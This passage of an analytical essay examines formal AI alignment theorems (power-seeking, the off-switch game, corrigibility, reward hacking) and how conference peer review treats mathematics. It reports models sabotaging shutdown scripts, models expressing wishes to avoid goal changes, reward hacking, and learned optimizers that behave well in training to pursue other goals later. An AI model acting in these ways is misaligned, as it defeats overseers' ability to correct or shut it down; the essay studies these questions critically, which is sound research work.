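Experimenters have since reported roughly the predicted behaviour. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a theoretical alignment paper, cites Palisade Research's 2025 finding that models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms and counts it as real-world confirmation of instrumental convergence. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models with human feedback makes them express a greater desire to acquire resources and avoid changes to their goals.

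Experiments in which trained models resist shutdown don't confirm the power-seeking theorems. Omohundro had predicted such resistance in 2008 without them. The 2021 paper added a claim about proportions of reward functions, and tests on a handful of similarly trained models can't check a proportion. The theorems also don't predict how often a particular model will interfere with a shutdown, or whether telling it not to will help. Krakovna and Kramar's result comes closer because it is about trained agents in new situations, but it needs an assumption about which goals training produces.

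A simpler explanation for sabotage is that a model rewarded in training for finishing tasks may remove a shutdown script as it would remove a bug, without any wider plan to survive. This fits Turner's later view that reward strengthens habits.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the shutdown mechanism fixed and varying how many different things the model could do if it stayed running. If the counting argument describes real models, resistance to shutdown should increase with the number of options. If the cause is a habit of finishing tasks, resistance should mostly disappear once the current task is done, much as LeCun said of the robot that has delivered its coffee. Dreamland could be a third condition, with an elaborate but harmless "off" state in place of a plain one.

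### Could reviewers have caught this?

A reviewer could have found some of these problems. Dreamland can be worked out by hand from the statement of the theorem, and the equal weighting of reassignments is in a footnote of the paper. Turner and colleagues also wrote that they expected their key conclusions to generalize beyond optimal policies in finite MDPs because the field aims to bring learned policies closer to optimal, and a reviewer could have asked for a better reason.

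The premise shift would have been harder to hold against them, because a reviewer who checked the claims about resources and harm against the proofs would have found those claims properly hedged.

Of the mistakes, a conference was least likely to catch the one about reward, because it is built into the field's standard assumptions. Ngo objected to it because he was asking about the goals of future systems. Turner had a ready answer about spherical cows (deliberately simplified models), and changed his mind only later. An author could have given a conference reviewer the same answer, and the reviewer would have had a few weeks at most to see what was wrong with it.

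## Whether mathematics persuades reviewers beyond what it proves

A reviewer who can't judge a claim about future AI can still see that a paper contains theorems. Mathematics may therefore help alignment papers get accepted by making them look rigorous, whether or not it supports their claims about danger. No single paper's review record can settle this. The CIRL paper's reviewers, for instance, thought little of its theorems, but NIPS accepted it anyway. Experiments and counts over thousands of submissions are better evidence, although none is about alignment.

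### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science and came to suspect that his new colleagues used equations partly to impress. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether a meaningless equation makes research look better. He recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. All reported having a postgraduate degree, 88% a master's and the rest a PhD.

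Each participant read the abstracts of two published papers and rated the quality of each from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson had added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned anything the equation's symbols could stand for.

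| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The intervals follow from the standard deviations in Eriksson's results. He concluded that the effect was absent among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. That conclusion is too strong for medicine, because a sample of 16 people is too small to rule out a gain larger than the one in the humanities. The evidence is better for mathematics, science and technology, where a gain of more than about 3 points would be surprising. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read over 100 research reports as among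 those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspected that mathematical training made the difference, but didn't test this separately.

Most reviewers at a machine learning conference belong in the first row of the table, so the experiment is, if anything, evidence against the suspicion. But it tested whether a nonsense equation impresses people, whereas the alignment theorems follow from their definitions and have some connection to the topic. A reviewer could easily reject a nonsense equation and still credit a correct theorem with a conclusion it doesn't support, and Eriksson's design could not have detected that error.

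### Mathiness

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, the economist Paul Romer (2015) called this subtler fault "mathiness". He defined it as a style that mixes words and symbols, as mathematical theory does, but leaves "ample room for slippage" between them, and between theoretical and empirical statements.

In Robert Solow's growth theory, "capital" corresponds to a variable in the equations, to figures in the national accounts and to machines that anyone can look at. Romer contrasted this with a 2010 paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, which introduced an input to production called "location". It has no unit, and they assumed without explanation that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asked whether an extra 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as an extra five-year-old. The symbol can't be translated back into words because nobody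 can tell what it stands for.

His other main example is a failure of interpretation. Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll built a model in which growth settles at a rate γ above zero, using an assumption that is hard to justify. They therefore offered an alternative, in which knowledge starts out bounded and new knowledge arrives at a very low rate β, and called the two versions "observationally equivalent". Writing g(β, T) for the alternative economy's growth rate at date T, Romer's objection is that

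$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\,\lim_{T\to\infty} g(\beta,T)=\gamma \qquad\text{but}\qquad \lim_{T\to\infty}\,\lim_{\beta\to 0} g(\beta,T)=0$$

For any fixed β, growth eventually reaches γ, but at any fixed date, growth is close to zero if β is small enough. People can only observe an economy at some date, so they could tell the two versions apart. Romer says that Lucas and Moll kept the claim even though he and others pointed this out to them before publication.

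Economists disagreed about who was guilty of mathiness. Romer had drawn on Per Krusell and Anthony Smith's critique of the theory in Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman's work on wealth. *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, a reply on the website of the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, argued that the mathiness was in Krusell and Smith's own paper, which it accused of "algebra untethered to the real world". Checking the algebra wouldn't resolve this, because the charge is about how the algebra relates to the economy. Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics*, a round-up of the debate, recalls an older defence of mathematics in economics, Paul Samuelson's 1947 complaint that putting inherently mathematical ideas into prose took "mental gymnastics of a peculiarly depraved type".

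In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) applied Romer's term "mathiness" to their own field. Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced postdoc told him that his paper needed more equations. The postdoc was describing how reviewing works, not endorsing it. Lipton and Steinhardt especially criticized "spurious theorems", which lend authority to an experimental paper without supporting its main claims. Steinhardt offered one of his own papers as an example.

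A well-known case is the paper that introduced Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks. It included a theorem that Adam converges on convex problems, which are shaped like a single bowl, although the paper was mostly about non-convex problems. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong. The error did little harm because people used Adam for its results in practice, not because of the theorem.

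Two of Lipton and Steinhardt's other complaints apply to alignment. They criticized Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for an equation that treats "intelligence" and "optimization power" as single numbers. They also objected to technical terms with suggestive everyday meanings, because the everyday meaning implies claims that nobody has argued for. One such term is POWER, which Turner and colleagues put in capitals to mark it as technical, although the title of their paper uses the ordinary word.

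Lipton and Steinhardt also reported that readers of their drafts replied that a faster, messier literature may make more progress overall, that high standards can delay unusual ideas, and that the people who invent things needn't be the ones who tidy up afterwards. These points are reasonable for Adam, since anyone who trained a network with it could find out whether it worked. They are weaker for a theorem about machines that don't exist yet, because readers have little besides the theorem to judge by.

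### Do papers with proofs do better?

Submissions with proofs had higher average scores and higher acceptance rates than other submissions in every year from 2020 to 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. In 2026, the conference accepted 39.6% of submissions with proofs and 34.2% of the rest. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), who report these figures in *SnapJudge*, counted a submission as having a proof if at least one passage opened with the word "Proof" and closed with an end-of-proof mark.

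The difference depends heavily on the research area. These are the gaps in acceptance rate, in percentage points:

| Year | Nine areas where proofs are common | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 2026 | 11.1 | 4.9 |

The gap between submissions with and without proofs is two to four times as large in areas where proofs are common, such as learning theory and reinforcement learning, as in areas where they are rare. If reviewers were simply in awe of mathematics they couldn't follow, proofs should help most where they are rare, as the nonsense equation did. Reviewers used to proofs should be the hardest to impress with notation, and they may expect proofs. In 2026, 78% of learning theory submissions had one, so a submission without one may well have been missing something the area requires.

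None of this shows how adding a proof to a given paper would affect its reviews, because authors who write proofs may also be more careful with their experiments or better at choosing problems. To find out, someone would have to send reviewers the same paper with and without its theorem, as Eriksson did with his abstracts.

Other studies point the same way but add less than they seem to:

- Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, trained a program to predict which ICLR 2017 papers the conference accepted. Its accuracy was 65.3%, and it lost 3.8 points without the count of theorems and 3.8 without the count of equations. But the dataset had only 427 papers, and by their stated split about 21 of those were for testing. A difference of 3.8 points is less than one paper.
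- Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, found that contribution scores at ICLR 2025 rose with the number of equations and tables. They stopped counting at ten of each, so a paper with ten equations looks the same as one with a hundred.
- *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) reports that accepted papers at a major language-processing conference tended to use more mathematics. The selected evidence for this is a single fragment of notation containing the letters z and x.

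The evidence on how much reviewers care about correctness is mixed. Kang and colleagues studied a small sample of reviews from another language-processing conference, ACL 2017, using only reviews that people had agreed to share. They found almost no correlation (0.01) between a paper's soundness score and the reviewer's overall recommendation, but a correlation of 0.59 between the recommendation and "substance", meaning the amount of work. The more recent *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that overall ratings at ICLR correlated most with contribution and next with soundness. Even that may overstate how much soundness matters because, as *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) points out, the same reviewer gives both scores, so a good overall impression can raise both.

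Acceptance also depends partly on luck. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) cites experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. Roughly half the papers that one committee accepted would not have been accepted by the other. A theorem may improve a paper's chances, but it doesn't come close to deciding the outcome.

### Who reads the appendix

The 2021 power-seeking paper is 12 pages long, or 44 with its appendices, which reviewers were probably free to skip. On ICML's 2026 confidence scale, only the top level means the reviewer checked the mathematics carefully. Reviewers that year had four weeks, from February 12 to March 12, to review all their assigned papers.

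There are well-known cases of errors getting through. Adam's convergence proof is one. Romer gives another from a 2009 paper by Lucas, where a proof requires α/γ to be less than 1. The same page has the formula

$$\gamma=\frac{\alpha\gamma}{\gamma+\delta}$$

which means that α = γ + δ. Since δ is positive, α/γ must be greater than 1. Romer thought this an easy slip to make and didn't count it as mathiness. What worried him was that no colleague, reviewer or editor had noticed. The papers on the off-switch game contain similar slips.

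Reviewers do catch some errors, though. For one of their tests, Huang and colleagues collected 17 proofs from withdrawn ICLR 2026 submissions in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw. We can't calculate an error rate from these cases, because a mistake that reviewers miss becomes known only if someone finds it later.

### When AI writes the proof

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026). The remaining manuscripts, roughly 400, are far more than any group of referees could read quickly.

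Five days earlier, the preprint server arXiv had limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap response to AI. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), reported 40,363 submissions in September, about twice the monthly figure two years before. Conference submissions have grown too. ICLR received 7,404 in 2024 and 19,814 in 2026.

AI already writes many of the proofs in these papers. Huang and colleagues trained a detector on human proofs from before 2022 and AI versions of the same proofs, and set it to raise a false alarm on about one in 10,000 passages. In computer science preprints, it flagged 0.1% of sampled proofs in 2023, 1.3% in 2024, 13.0% in 2025 and 37.3% in the first eight months of 2026. Some of the flagged proofs may be human work that AI polished, and the detector misses some AI-written proofs.

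A long, correct proof used to be evidence of months of work and some skill, whatever it proved. Romer worried that mathiness would drive out real theory because it takes little effort to produce and is hard to tell apart from real theory. With AI, correct theorems take little effort too. If part of the advantage of having a proof came from the effort it signalled, that advantage should now be shrinking. The gap in ICLR's nine proof-heavy areas fell from 15.4 points to 11.1 in two years, but it rose slightly in the other areas, and three years of data are too few to establish a trend.

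AI can also help reviewers check proofs. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the 17 flawed proofs and 13 others that reviewers had described as correct. Reasoning that every published proof has some defect, they asked the model to find the worst one in each, try to repair it, and score its severity from 0 to 10. A score of 5 or more meant at least a real hole that needed a new argument. The model gave such scores to 12 of the 17 flawed proofs but only 2 of the 13 controls. A reviewer would find that useful, even though the model missed five flaws. OpenAI released a stronger model while the team was still writing the paper.

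Conference rules now have to cover AI use by both authors and reviewers. ICML lets authors use AI in their research and writing but holds them responsible for everything in the paper. It assigns each reviewer a policy on using language models, which determines whether the reviewer may ask one about a proof.

### What a checked proof settles

Checking a proof in Lean is different from asking a language model for its opinion. Lean is a programming language for mathematics. An author, human or AI, writes the definitions, theorem and proof in it, and a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. If the code passes and contains no unproved placeholders or extra axioms, the derivation is beyond reasonable doubt.

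The main theorem of the off-switch game is short enough to show what the program would be checking. When the robot considers finitely many values U₁, …, Uₙ for its action, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the theorem is

$$\max\Big(\sum_i p_iU_i,\;0\Big)\;\le\;\sum_i p_i\max(U_i,0)$$

This holds for any real numbers Uᵢ and any non-negative pᵢ, even if the pᵢ don't add up to 1. Nothing in it refers to a human, a robot or a switch. The right-hand side is the value of waiting only if the supervisor allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, which is an assumption of the game's design. Lean would accept the theorem even if every real supervisor pressed buttons at random.

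Lean would have caught several of the errors in the alignment papers. It would have rejected the swapped cases in the off-switch proofs and any calculation giving Turner's figure of 91% for his counterexample. Laidlaw and colleagues relied on a stronger version of the CIRL corollary than the one in the 2016 paper, and their Lean code would not have compiled if they had tried to use the published version that way. Reviewer 4 would never have doubted the proof of CIRL's first theorem.

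Lean can miss errors in the statement of a theorem. It rejects a proof step with a wrong sign, but if the wrong sign is in a definition, it can verify a valid proof about the wrong quantity. A theorem can also be true because nothing meets its conditions. No numbers satisfy the misprinted condition in the corollary by Wängberg and colleagues. If the corollary had said that the robot prefers to act whenever this condition holds, it would have been true, and a checker would have passed it.

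Someone therefore has to read the definitions and decide whether they match what the paper claims in English. For the 2021 power-seeking paper, a version with checked proofs could let a reviewer skip most of the appendix, but the reviewer would still have to read the 19 or so non-trivial definitions that Ofer counted. Checking the proofs also wouldn't have prevented Turner from misstating his theorem in plain English, or shown him that a trained system isn't necessarily trying to get reward.

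AI could still help with the translation step. Once the definitions are in code, it is easy to change them and check whether the theorem still holds. A reviewer could ask for a version in which the environment keeps a log of the agent's actions, or one in which 90 dream states replace the single "off" state. Ofer and Thorstad found those problems by hand, in Thorstad's case years after publication. An automated search might have found them before the paper went to a conference. The authors would then have needed evidence about real machines to argue that a real machine's situation is more like their version than like the variants.

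## Which alignment arguments became theorems and what was left out

Checking a proof means taking its definitions as given, and an author who wants a theorem has good reason to choose definitions that lead to one. If most authors do this, the published theorems will be a skewed sample of the alignment arguments that worried people. The parts of those arguments that fit no model could be missing from the literature even if every proof is correct.

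### Krugman's empty maps

Paul Krugman's *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* describes how economics lost a good idea for about thirty years because nobody could model it. In the 1940s and 1950s, some economists argued that modernization is self-reinforcing. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan imagined moving 20,000 workers from the land into a new shoe factory. The factory would probably lose money on its own, but if many industries opened factories at once, their better-paid workers would provide the customers. The argument needs economies of scale, since otherwise someone could build a smaller factory. Economies of scale imply firms big enough to influence prices, and until the mid-1970s economists only knew how to model a whole economy if no firm was that big.

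Nobody refuted the idea, but by the time Krugman was a student in the 1970s, it had come to seem "not so much wrong as meaningless". He compares this to European maps of Africa. Early maps showed Timbuktu and the River Niger, along with men whose mouths were in their stomachs. Later mapmakers accepted only reports from reliable travellers with sextants and compasses, so the coastline became accurate and the interior went blank. The development economist Arthur Lewis escaped this neglect because his theory of surplus labour left out economies of scale. Theorists could model it with the tools they had, and they wrote a great many papers about it. Krugman thinks the evidence for Lewis's theory was weak and the neglected idea was more interesting.

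In 1989, Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny finally modelled Rosenstein-Rodan's story, and Krugman's version of their model takes three pages. In an example with invented numbers, each industry has 10 workers, who make one unit each by traditional methods. A modern factory needs 4 workers to open and 0.4 more for each unit, but must pay w times the traditional wage. A lone modern factory still sells 10 units at a price of 1 and needs 8 workers, so it makes a profit only if w is below 1.25. If every industry modernizes, each makes 15 units with its 10 workers and makes a profit if w is below 1.5. When w is between 1.25 and 1.5, the same country with the same technology can either stay poor or industrialize.

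Krugman also defends models this way. The story sounded as if it had to be true when told in prose, whereas the model shows that it might be true and lets economists identify which wage to measure. He adds that people who refuse to use models end up relying on metaphors, which are just less explicit models.

If alignment followed the same course as development economics, the arguments that became theorems should be the ones that suited existing tools, and the rest should have been neglected without anyone refuting them. Shutdown seems to have suited the tools, as Lewis's surplus labour did. It is a single state in an MDP that the agent can't leave, and Turner admitted that concentrating on survival saved him page space. The argument about resources seems closer to economies of scale, which were hard to model. It remained a conjecture in the 2021 paper, and Wentworth had explained why an MDP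 handles resources badly.

### Two papers from 2015

This comparison is flawed because Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had already modelled resources in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2015). They divided the universe into regions. An agent's actions in a region can use up resources or yield them, and the agent may be indifferent to what happens in some regions, including one where people live. Roughly, they proved that if the agent can get more resources out of such a region than it uses there, and can use the surplus elsewhere, then leaving the region alone is not optimal.

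That is much closer to Bostrom's worry than anything Turner proved about shutdown. But Thorstad names it as the exception among power-seeking theorems, most of which build on the model by Turner and colleagues. One reason may be that the conclusion follows almost directly from the premises, since Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the region contains useful resources and the agent then takes them. Another may be that reinforcement learning researchers already know what an MDP is, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares had to teach readers a new kind of universe.

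The other paper, *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, sets out what a good shutdown button would require. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates these requirements as five criteria. The agent should shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the button, not try to get the button pressed, build only successors that also respect the button, and otherwise do its task.

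Soares and colleagues examined an idea of Armstrong's called utility indifference. The agent acts, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. Let V_N(a) be the most it can earn from its task after first action a if nobody presses, V_S(a) the most it can earn from shutting down if somebody does, and p(a) the probability of a press. The designers add a bonus to the shutdown branch that makes up the difference:

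$$EU(a)=(1-p(a))\,V_N(a)+p(a)\,\big[V_S(a)+\big(V_N(a)-V_S(a)\big)\big]=V_N(a)$$

The probability p(a) cancels, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent a button press. It also has no reason to keep the button working. If maintaining the wiring takes any effort away from the task, the agent will neglect it, and it is willing to build helpers that have no button. Carey's robot, which received exactly the reward it would have got by continuing, had the same weakness.

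Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they knew of met all their criteria. They kept the criteria and reported the failure, which is some evidence against the theory that authors adjust their definitions until a proof goes through. Their paper appeared at an AAAI workshop, while the off-switch game, which asked a narrower question and got a clear answer, appeared in the main programme of IJCAI. That fits a preference for positive results, but two papers are too few to establish one.

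### Objectives with something missing

Two later NeurIPS papers addressed the oldest warning in the field, that a machine will pursue the objective it was given rather than the one its designer intended. Russell had argued in prose in 2014 that an optimizer will often push variables left out of its objective to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, turned this argument into a theorem. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and the machine's objective includes only some of them. The theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing such an objective indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

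Suppose a farm has 10 hectares, x of wheat and y of woodland, and the owner values them at ln x + ln y. A robot that accounts only for wheat starts with 2 hectares of wheat.

| Wheat | Woodland | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the robot does some good, which would make the mistake hard to notice. The harm comes from continuing, and it grows without limit as the woodland approaches zero. If a law protects 4 hectares of woodland, the robot stops at a value of 3.18 and leaves the owner better off than before. The paper replaces Russell's "often" with conditions that can be checked, and recommends letting people update the objective as they go. The model doesn't cover how the robot came to have that objective, or whether anyone would stop it before it felled the last tree.

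Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), asked when a simplified reward, or proxy, is safe. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. It seems reasonable to expect a proxy that only ignores some fine distinctions to be safe. For example, suppose a robot earns a true reward of 2 for cleaning both rooms, 1 for one room and 0 for none, while the proxy gives 1 for both rooms and 0 otherwise. This proxy never gives a worse outcome a higher reward than a better one.

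The robot may also be unreliable. Policy A cleans both rooms half the time and neither room the other half, so its proxy reward is 0.5 and its true reward is 1.0. Policy B cleans both rooms 40% of the time and one room otherwise, so its proxy reward is 0.4 and its true reward is 1.4. Moving from B to A raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that such conflicts are nearly unavoidable when policies can involve chance. A proxy is then safe in their sense only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

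The result went against a common intuition, but "hackable" means only that a bad pair of policies exists. Training might never move a robot from B to A, and the definition treats a trivial loss the same as a disaster.

### An argument with no formal object

Skalse also co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) with Evan Hubinger and three others. The paper, which contains very little mathematics, warns that a trained network might itself search for plans that score well by some objective, and that this objective could differ from the one used in training. A network that understood its situation might even behave well during training in order to pursue a different objective later.

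The usual tools fail here. A network that searches for a plan and one that has memorized the same answers have the same policy in an MDP, so the theory doesn't distinguish them, and the claim by Hubinger and colleagues is about that difference. Lack of mathematical ability doesn't explain why they wrote their argument in prose either, since their coauthor Scott Garrabrant is a mathematician known for work on logical uncertainty. Krugman makes the same point about Albert Hirschman, the most eloquent opponent of formal models in development economics, who had earlier contributed to the formal theory of devaluation.

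The paper remained a preprint, but its ideas didn't fade, contrary to what Krugman's account would predict. Part of its argument reached ICML in 2022 through the experiment in which an agent collected keys and ignored the chests. Machine learning conferences have always accepted experiments as well as proofs, so a claim that nobody can prove may still get in if somebody can test it.

### A corrigible agent, with proofs

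Ten years after *Corrigibility*, Nayebi proved that no agent that maximizes a single reward can meet all five of the paper's criteria across a certain class of environments, and offered a way around this result. The impossibility theorem depends heavily on its assumptions that being off gives zero reward forever, catastrophes give more than zero, and the agent can replace its reward with a larger constant one.

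The proposed agent has five separate scores, for deference, keeping the switch usable, truthfulness, caution and the task. The deference score is +1 if the agent waits for the human and −1 if it acts or switches itself off. The scores are weighted so that earlier ones dominate. For example, with weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 and a task score between −1 and 1, acting without asking loses the agent 20 points. It could gain back at most 19 from truthfulness, caution and the task together, so it waits. The theorem is correct, but it is close to the claim that an agent will wait if waiting scores highest.

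The second score, for keeping the switch usable, has no effect in the 2025 preprint. The preprint defines the "off" states as all the states that result when the agent switches itself off, or when it waits and the human replies "off". It then calls the switch functional if waiting and getting the reply "off" leads to one of those states, which is true by definition. A robot that has cut the wire and keeps working after the human says "off" is therefore counted as off. Listing the off states in advance would fix this.

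A more important gap is that the abstract says the guarantees still hold if the agent learns each score with a small mean-squared error, while the theorems assume a bound on the largest error in any possible history. A network that is off by 1 on one history out of 10,000 and right about the rest has a mean-squared error of 0.0001 but a largest error of 1, and that one history may be the first in which somebody tries to switch the agent off. Hubinger and colleagues were worried about this kind of case. The theorems treat this hardest part of the informal argument as an error term, and Nayebi describes what remains as the standard machine learning problem of estimating the scores accurately.

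Nayebi also proved that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof takes an arbitrary computer program and builds an agent that idles until the program halts and then violates corrigibility. Deciding whether that agent ever violates corrigibility would therefore decide whether the program halts, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible in general. The same proof would work if the agent did something harmless instead, so the theorem is about programs rather than about AI. A more useful result is that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. For example, a robot can defer perfectly to someone who keeps approving bad ideas. The published version, Nayebi (2026), appeared at an AAAI workshop on machine ethics.

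### What the definitions dropped

| Informal claim | Formal object | Kept | Dropped | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot should learn what people want | Game with a shared reward that only the human knows (CIRL) | Uncertainty, teaching | How to make a machine care about that reward | NIPS 2016 |
| A robot will resist its off switch | One choice: act, wait or switch off | The robot's doubt, the human's reliability | Robots with a wrong model of people | IJCAI 2017 |
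| Most goals make power useful | MDP and orbits of reward functions | Survival, open options | Resources, harm to people, learned goals | NeurIPS 2021, extended 2022 |
| Agents will take resources from others | Regions that use and yield resources | Resources | How an agent comes to be indifferent to people | AAAI workshop, 2016 |
| A safe agent accepts shutdown | Utility function with a button | Incentives around the button | How to train such an agent | AAAI workshop, 2015 |
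| An incomplete objective does harm | Attributes that compete for resources | Neglect of whatever is missing | Where the objective came from | NeurIPS 2020 |
| Machines exploit flawed rewards | Pairs of reward functions | Conflict between proxy and truth | Whether training finds the flaw, and how bad it is | NeurIPS 2022 |
| Trained systems may have goals of their own | None | Everything, in prose | Nothing, but also no proof | Preprint, 2019 |
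| Deference can come before the task | Five weighted scores | Waiting for approval | Rare errors in what the agent learned | AAAI workshop, 2026 |

Nearly every model in the table starts with an agent that already has a goal and leaves out how training produced that goal. The only argument mainly about where goals come from is also the only one with no formal object. This is good evidence of a central gap in the formal work, which Krakovna and Kramar's model of trained agents began to fill in 2023.

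The theorems lack a step from ordinary power-seeking to catastrophe, but the informal argument lacked it too, so formalization can hardly have removed it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the informal argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions to show that shutdown would be catastrophically difficult. The argument would have to cover the particular situations in which an agent's actions lead to an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom's general thesis doesn't. Thorstad says theorists turned to theorems because the informal arguments had failed to persuade people.

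Choosing an MDP limits which questions an author can ask, but the resulting theorems can still go against the author's views. Turner found a counterexample to his slogan. Tarsney thinks there is "something importantly right" about power as a convergent goal, but he proved a limit on what any such goal can predict. Garber and colleagues showed in 2025 that giving the human more information can make a robot less likely to wait for her.

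### A prose paper at two conferences

The clearest case of a conference objecting to prose arguments is ICML's 2023 rejection of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. The paper argues, without theorems, that systems trained by current methods could learn to deceive their supervisors and seek power. *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a thread on a forum that mocks people like Ngo, quotes his account of the decision. He wrote that ICML allowed position papers but had found the paper's key concerns too "speculative" and the paper "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". The blog post *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, which doesn't name the conference, gives the same reason and reports that the chair overruled reviewers who had liked the paper.

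This account comes from a disappointed author through an unfriendly forum, so the quotations may be selective. Still, it resembles Krugman's story, even in its vocabulary. He thought a paper like Rosenstein-Rodan's would have been "unpublishable" after 1970. ICML's published criteria were broader than the reported objection, because reviewers could credit a paper's potential impact as well as what it had objectively established.

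ICLR then accepted the paper for its 2024 conference. The paper had begun with Ngo's 2022 post, *what misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, and a commenter there believed ICLR was the first major machine learning conference to accept a general case for misalignment as an existential risk. The ICLR version has a section defending "pre-formal" analysis, on the grounds that neural networks are too opaque to verify and that new abilities can appear with little warning. According to a note on the reviewed manuscript, its main contribution is conceptual analysis, "as is typical for ICLR position papers".

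The paper had changed, though. According to the forum thread, the abstract at the time of the ICML submission described how misaligned systems might "irreversibly undermine human control over the world". The ICLR abstract ends more mildly, describing systems that would be hard to align and might appear aligned when they aren't. It also mentions a review of emerging evidence, and the paper includes a small experiment in which GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own nature and training. Reviewers may have asked for these changes, or the authors may have reconsidered the old wording. Either way, the changes brought the content closer to what the authors could support, without using a theorem.

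Critics were also able to find the weak step in the prose argument. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* accepts most of the paper's mechanisms but objects to the claim that more capable systems will learn goals broad enough to threaten civilization. It gives the example of a good father, who wants some resources for his children but not unlimited resources. The post also asks for more explicit theory, and for stories like those economists put beside their models to show how the models relate to the world.

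ICML opened its separate track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), an ICML position paper, is entirely conceptual. It distinguishes three ideals that researchers call alignment (reliability at tasks, good social judgement and avoiding an AI takeover) and argues that work on one often undermines another. That argument would be hard to write as a theorem without first settling what "alignment" means, which the paper presents as unsettled.

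AI also creates a problem for the new tracks, because it can produce opinions even more easily than proofs. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 of about 970 position papers without review for breaking its policy on AI use. It planned to request evidence of substantial human involvement for another 123.

### Other reasons for the gaps

Reviewers' tastes are only one possible cause of the pattern, since authors also use the methods they know. Russell had helped to define inverse reinforcement learning sixteen years before he and his colleagues introduced the cooperative version. Turner's coauthor and doctoral adviser, Prasad Tadepalli, is a reinforcement learning researcher. Soares and his colleagues used utility functions because researchers at MIRI thought about agents in terms of decision theory, and presumably none of them needed conference papers to keep their jobs.

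Fashion also influenced which arguments became theorems. Most of these papers were written just after reinforcement learning systems had beaten the world's best Go players, when it was natural to picture advanced AI as a reward maximizer. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner says this picture led him to have "misdirected thousands of hours" into proving power-seeking theorems. By his account, he was trying to model the systems he believed people would build, not picking the problems that were easiest to prove.

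The subject is also hard to formalize. Ngo's 2022 post gives the lack of formal frameworks as a reason to expect alignment to be hard, and notes that "energy" was a vague term in 17th-century physics before it became precise. It may not yet be possible for anyone to define what a neural network is trying to do, regardless of where they want to publish.

Difficulty best explains why the argument about learned optimizers stayed in prose, since its authors could do the mathematics and had good reason to. Two people had already modelled resources by 2015, so difficulty doesn't explain why resources dropped out again once the MDP became the standard setting. A preference for familiar tools better explains that. Reviewers' taste is the most likely cause only for the paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, and reviewers at another conference took a different view within a year.
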